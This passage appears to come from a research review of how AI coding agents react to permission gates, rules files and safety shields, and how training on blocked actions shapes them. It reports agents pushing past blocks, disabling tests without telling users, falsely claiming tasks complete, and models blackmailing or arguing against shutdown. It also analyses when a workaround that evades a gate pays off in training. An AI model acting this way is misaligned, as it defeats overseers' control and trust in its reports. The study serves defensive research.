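*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested working products instead of continuing old sessions. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects with their permission prompts turned off. They had either no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of similar length. All except Gemini CLI also faced situations that tempted them to cross a boundary, and in those situations the rules file included an extra rule about the boundary.

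In three of the four kinds of situation, a gate between the agents and a mock online service logged and blocked every forbidden request, and returned an error that identified it as a gate. Agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs.

Four of those five runs contained a single forbidden request. In the fifth, OpenCode sent seven. It identified a gate as the cause of the block, and its final message cited a project rule requiring a second person's confirmation, which it didn't have. Identifying the gate may have discouraged further forbidden requests in the other four runs, but no runs with an error that looked like a fault were available for comparison, and four runs is a very small sample.

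One of the situations resembled the read-only file. The approved way to reach a service returned a refusal, and the project's documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". Agents tried the older route in only 2 of 45 runs, and 30 of the 45 had no added rule about it. The refusal was no more informative than a read-only error, but the label ruled out the alternative. This suggests that a denial could work better if it also rules out obvious workarounds, although the agents and tasks differed too much from Lim and Neo's for a direct comparison.

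The clearest sign that the rules file mattered was how OpenCode handled credentials it found in the projects. Without the file, it used them in all five runs. With a rule against using credentials that nobody had given it for the task, it tried to use them in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the request. The samples are again tiny, but the difference is in the same direction as for read-only files.

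The experiment can't show whether the rules file prevents crossings without the gate. Because of a mistake in the script, all runs with the rules file or no file had the gate in the three situations that involved the service. The only runs without the gate in those situations used the neutral file, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs.

Written rules can also have side effects. The file required some requests to be safe to repeat, and Codex applied this to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it. Its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri considers Codex's reading of the rule defensible. Operators who add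 a rule to prevent workarounds should check how it affects ordinary work.

### Persistence after unexplained errors

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents get no explanation. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first in an open environment and then under restrictions like those of a cautious employer. At the strictest level, the agents could reach only approved websites, write only to certain folders and not use administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered each one when an action failed with an ordinary error.

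The researchers confirmed that 82 of the tasks were still possible under the strictest policy. The results on those were:

| Outcome | Open environment | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The restrictions mostly turned successes into timeouts and wrong answers, and agents hardly ever gave up sooner. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the limit on administrator rights. The limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex count their reviewers' decisions, so they wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that kept hitting errors like these.

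"Stopped early" is a rough measure of giving up. It covers failed runs that were among the fastest tenth for their task, regardless of what the agent reported. An agent that spent an hour trying alternatives and then honestly told the user about the block would fall into another category.

Not all of this persistence was bad. The researchers ran each of two tasks 100 times under the strictest policy and found that the median cost roughly tripled. They attributed almost all of the increase to "workaround construction", such as building software from its source code when a download failed, but their use of the term includes routes that the policy allowed. The researchers had to find new, permitted solutions to 32 of the 82 tasks, and an agent that stopped at the first error would have missed them.

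The best an agent could do on the seven impossible tasks was report the problem early and accurately. An agent that sees only a generic error can't easily tell these tasks from the other 82. A denial that named the restriction and listed the approved sources might have saved many attempts on the possible tasks and ended the impossible ones sooner, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this kind of denial.

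### From a fault to a prohibition

The read-only test is good evidence that two of the three models treated the error differently once they had a rule that covered it. It is weaker evidence about reasons given with a veto, because the models had the rule from the project's own instructions before they chose a plan. An agent gets the reason for a veto after it has committed to a plan, usually in a tool's output, and Woo and colleagues found that the position of a message can change its effect.

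The rule explained the error and also ruled out some workarounds by forbidding changes to the file's permissions. A veto with the reason "this file is protected" would show that the error was deliberate, but the agent might still conclude that only a direct edit was forbidden. Codex is instructed not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, which addresses this gap, though OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without that instruction.

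An agent may not need to know the reason for a prohibition to recognise it. "Blocked by classifier" is enough to distinguish a veto from a broken file, and it reveals nothing that would help an agent follow the rule's wording but not its purpose. But it also doesn't help the agent find a permitted route. Lim and Neo's method could separate these effects by having the simulated tools return a plain error, a notice that a policy blocked the edit, or a notice that also gives the reason.

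Some agents recognise the prohibition and carry on anyway, as Kimi K3 did in at least one session and OpenCode did with its seven requests. This also happens in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The examples include agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests and then did so without telling the user. In cases like these, the agent already had the information that a better denial message would provide. The 2% is a share of all sessions, not just those with a block, so it can't be compared with the 13 in 100 for Kimi K3.

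## Training models on blocked actions

A clearer denial message won't stop an agent that recognises a prohibition and carries on anyway. Training on blocked actions might, because it changes how the model tends to act, but it can also teach the model which violations a gate misses.

### Three routes from a veto to later behaviour

A veto can influence what an agent does next in three ways:

- **Within a task:** the denial stays in the text the model reads until the task ends.
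- **Through memory:** the agent or its software saves a note about the denial and retrieves it in later tasks. The model itself doesn't change.
- **Through training:** the developer uses the denial to adjust the model's parameters, so the lesson can affect every later conversation.

The best evidence about giving reasons for denials comes from studies of single tasks, such as Sankar and colleagues' comparison of denials with and without reasons. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a gate that also works within a task. It gives the agent the manual passage that its call violated and suggests another call.

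Some training studies also belong under the first heading because they trained the gate, not the agent. Sun and colleagues trained the model that checks the agent's plans, and *ToolSafe* (2026) trained its guard model with reinforcement learning. In both cases, the agent only read the resulting feedback. Studies of memory and of training the agent itself cover feedback more broadly, and none isolates the effect of the reason for a veto.

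### Notes carried between tasks

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) left the agent's model unchanged but updated its written safety notes after each of 1,024 simulated tasks. The share of tasks with an unsafe outcome fell from 28% with fixed notes to 18% with updated ones, and the share the agent completed rose from 44% to 75%.

The updates also changed the agent's permissions and how the system applied the guard's verdicts, so part of the improvement may come from a better gate. The feedback came from the benchmark's own scoring, which is probably more reliable than a real gate. The 620 security tasks also came from only 31 groups of similar tasks, so a lesson from one task often applied to another.

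In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) varied the feedback given to an agent that attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each and wrote a note after every attempt. The agent's success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also got the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

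This resembles the difference between a denial without a reason and one with a reason, but a full solution contains much more than a reason, and the agent could then retry the same task. The feedback was also about failed tasks, not vetoes. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

Notes written by one model also helped another, which suggests that a mistake could spread the same way. If an agent saves a rule based on a false positive, other agents may avoid a harmless action. Memory could also preserve a workaround as a successful approach, because the benchmark counts any attempt that ends with correct records as a success, whatever route the agent took.

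### Shielding

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward. Its early actions are close to random, so it can do a lot of damage before it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor, called a *shield*, that prevents this. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it chooses.

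One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow valve can add 2 litres a second and, once opened, has to stay open for three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A monitor that reacted only when the tank was full would be too late.

Suppose the learner tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The developer then has to decide what reward to record for the attempt. With a penalty, the learner can learn that opening the valve at this level is a bad choice, although it isn't guaranteed to learn to avoid every unsafe action. Without a penalty, the attempt earns the same reward as leaving the valve closed, so the rewards give the learner no basis for telling the two apart.

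Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. A learner trained without penalties may depend on it completely and could overflow the tank soon after losing the shield.

Penalties can also make learning worse. In one experiment, a robot had to cross a grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. It found the best path only when it could offer the shield three ranked choices and received no penalty for unsafe ones. In a driving simulation, a shielded car trained without penalties never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

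More recent work has found similar benefits while the shield is on. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but still slipped into lava throughout training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained without knowledge of the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, provided the filter stays on. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the agent's reward and lets the agent adapt to the filter's interventions.

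According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), other researchers penalise blocked actions, sometimes in proportion to the size of the correction, and some aim to phase the filter out. Learners don't always rely on the filter more as they train. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made fewer corrections to a drifting car as training went on. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the car would drive without the filter.

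A shield needs a model of which actions are unsafe in each situation. Such a model is feasible for a water tank, and perhaps for a customer-service agent with a written manual. *MENTOR* describes a version that changes next-word probabilities as the agent writes a tool call, to steer it towards permitted tools and values. But nobody can list every unsafe command that a coding agent might write. Gates for such agents rely on judgement and miss some violations, so developers have also tried to train the agents themselves to act safely.

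### Rewards based on safety checks

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulated environment to handle benign, sensitive and malicious inputs differently. The agents became more resistant to attacks and still performed well on harmless tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge model that compares whole attempts, so it can rank an early refusal above one that comes after the agent has done half the work. A simple safe-or-unsafe verdict would miss this difference.

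*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed rewards work better. In one version, a guard model scored each completed attempt +1 or −1. In another, the reward combined many yes-or-no checks on the agent's choice of tools, the values it entered, its final answer and its helpfulness. In the table below, risk is the average of four safety tests (lower is better), and tool use is the score on a test of ordinary tool calls (higher is better).

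| | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | GLM-4.7-Flash: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Guard's verdict | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Detailed checks | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

Training on the guard's verdicts roughly halved the risk for both Qwen models. Detailed checks reduced it further, by 10 points for the smaller model but only 3 for the larger one. When trained on verdicts, GLM-4.7-Flash mostly repeated itself or failed to call tools. That version had the lowest risk score of the three GLM versions because an agent that can't act does little harm, so a developer comparing them only on safety scores would have chosen a model that didn't work.

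This is evidence for detailed rewards, but not for explaining reasons to the agent, because training reduced the checks to a single number and the agent never read them. The detailed version also rewarded helpfulness, which the guard's verdict didn't cover, so the two versions differed in more than their level of detail.

### When a workaround pays

Models trained against a monitor can learn to pass the monitor's checks without following the rule it is meant to enforce. Loye and colleagues added a penalty to their reward to discourage one such shortcut.

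Suppose a workaround earns 1 if it goes unnoticed and costs 1 if the gate catches it, which happens with probability *p*. On average, it is worth:

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1 = 1 − 2*p*

A safe alternative always earns a reward of 0.2. If the gate catches 90% of workarounds, a workaround has an expected reward of −0.8, and training favours the safe alternative. If the model learns from its denials which workarounds the gate misses, the share caught, *p*, might fall to 0.3. A workaround then has an expected reward of 0.4, and training favours it. The two options are equal when *p* is 0.4.

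Withholding reasons wouldn't necessarily keep *p* high. A model may make thousands of attempts in training, and it learns what the gate blocks even from denials without reasons. Reasons could speed up this learning, but they could also make the safe alternative easier to find. If a reason raises the value of that alternative from 0.2 to 0.5, for instance by saving the agent several failed attempts, the safe alternative is the better choice even when *p* is 0.3. The effect of reasons in training therefore depends on whether they help the model more with evading the rule or with following it.

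The developer can also change the rewards or the gate:

| Training set-up | Workaround | Safe alternative | Honest report | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate catches 90% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Safe alternative |
| Gate catches 30% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Workaround |
| Gate catches 30%, reports earn 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Honest report |
| Gate catches 30%, reports earn 0.5 and safe alternatives 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Safe alternative |
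| Gate covers the outcome and catches 80% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | Safe alternative |

Rewarding an honest report of the block makes the workaround less attractive, but a reward of 0.5 is also higher than the reward for the safe alternative, so the agent would learn to report problems it could have solved. If the safe alternative is rewarded slightly more than the report, the agent does best by finishing the task safely when it can and reporting the block when it can't.

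Another way to protect the gate is to have it check the outcome instead of the route. In the earlier example of the blocked bank transfer, a gate might check only one payment tool, and an agent that learned this could get around it by using another. If the gate checks any movement of money out of the account, knowing this would help the agent little, and *p* might fall only from 0.9 to 0.8.

A developer could also raise the penalty for being caught. If the penalty is 2 instead of 1, a workaround with a 30% chance of detection has an expected reward of only 0.1, which is less than that of the original safe alternative. But the agent receives the same penalty for false positives, so it may learn to avoid harmless actions as well.

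### Verdicts and purposes

Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behavior out of its models.

Researchers first collected about 10,000 examples of a model facing similar dilemmas, and used a judge model to keep only those in which the model behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples by instructing the model to think about matters such as honesty, established rules and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about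 3%.

The model behaved well in every example in both sets, so rating the examples "acceptable" would not have distinguished the sets. The more effective responses explained why the model acted as it did. They may also have differed from the others in other ways, since the instruction encouraged deference and openness too.

A third training set was less similar to the test than the first two. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on it worked about as well as training on a set of dilemmas 28 times its size. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered, because leaving out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%.

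Training on scenarios like the test also failed to improve behaviour on a broader set of checks, even though it improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An agent trained only on a gate's verdicts could likewise behave well in the cases the gate covers and badly elsewhere.

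de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried the idea on a trivial habit. They trained a small model on maths problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed 10% of its answers. When every training example began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 95%. But when they replaced that sentence with a neutral one that didn't mention boxes, it still boxed 63%, and the researchers can't explain why. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the added sentence meant. The sentence also only stated the rule, so the experiment didn't test whether knowing its purpose helps.

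Reasons can strengthen bad habits as well. In another of their tests, de la Fuente and Conmy trained versions of a model to argue against being shut down. The version whose training examples gave the fullest reasons why it should survive resisted shutdown most strongly in new situations. So a gate that gave a persuasive reason for a bad rule might spread the rule's effects further.

It is unclear how long such lessons last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But de la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on unrelated, harmless material could erase a different model's good behaviour.

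Teaching a model the purposes behind blocks also wouldn't remove the incentive in the table above. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training environment encouraged that.

### Training on a gate's own denials

A direct test would train three copies of one agent on the same blocked actions. The first would get only a penalty, the second would also get the rule, and the third would get the rule and its purpose. Researchers would then test each copy on new tasks that had an unmonitored route to the forbidden outcome, and count how often it took that route. Running some tasks with the gate switched off would show whether the agents had come to depend on it. None of the studies described here ran this test. Loye and colleagues varied the reward but not what the agent read, while Kutasov and colleagues varied the reasoning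 but used examples of good behaviour instead of vetoes.

Companies that run gates have many real denials they could train agents on, but many of these may be mistakes. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's error rates, about seven in ten denials were mistaken, so a developer who trained an agent on all of them would penalise harmless actions more than twice as often as harmful ones. If the log included the reason for each denial, the developer could at least find groups of false positives and remove them before training.
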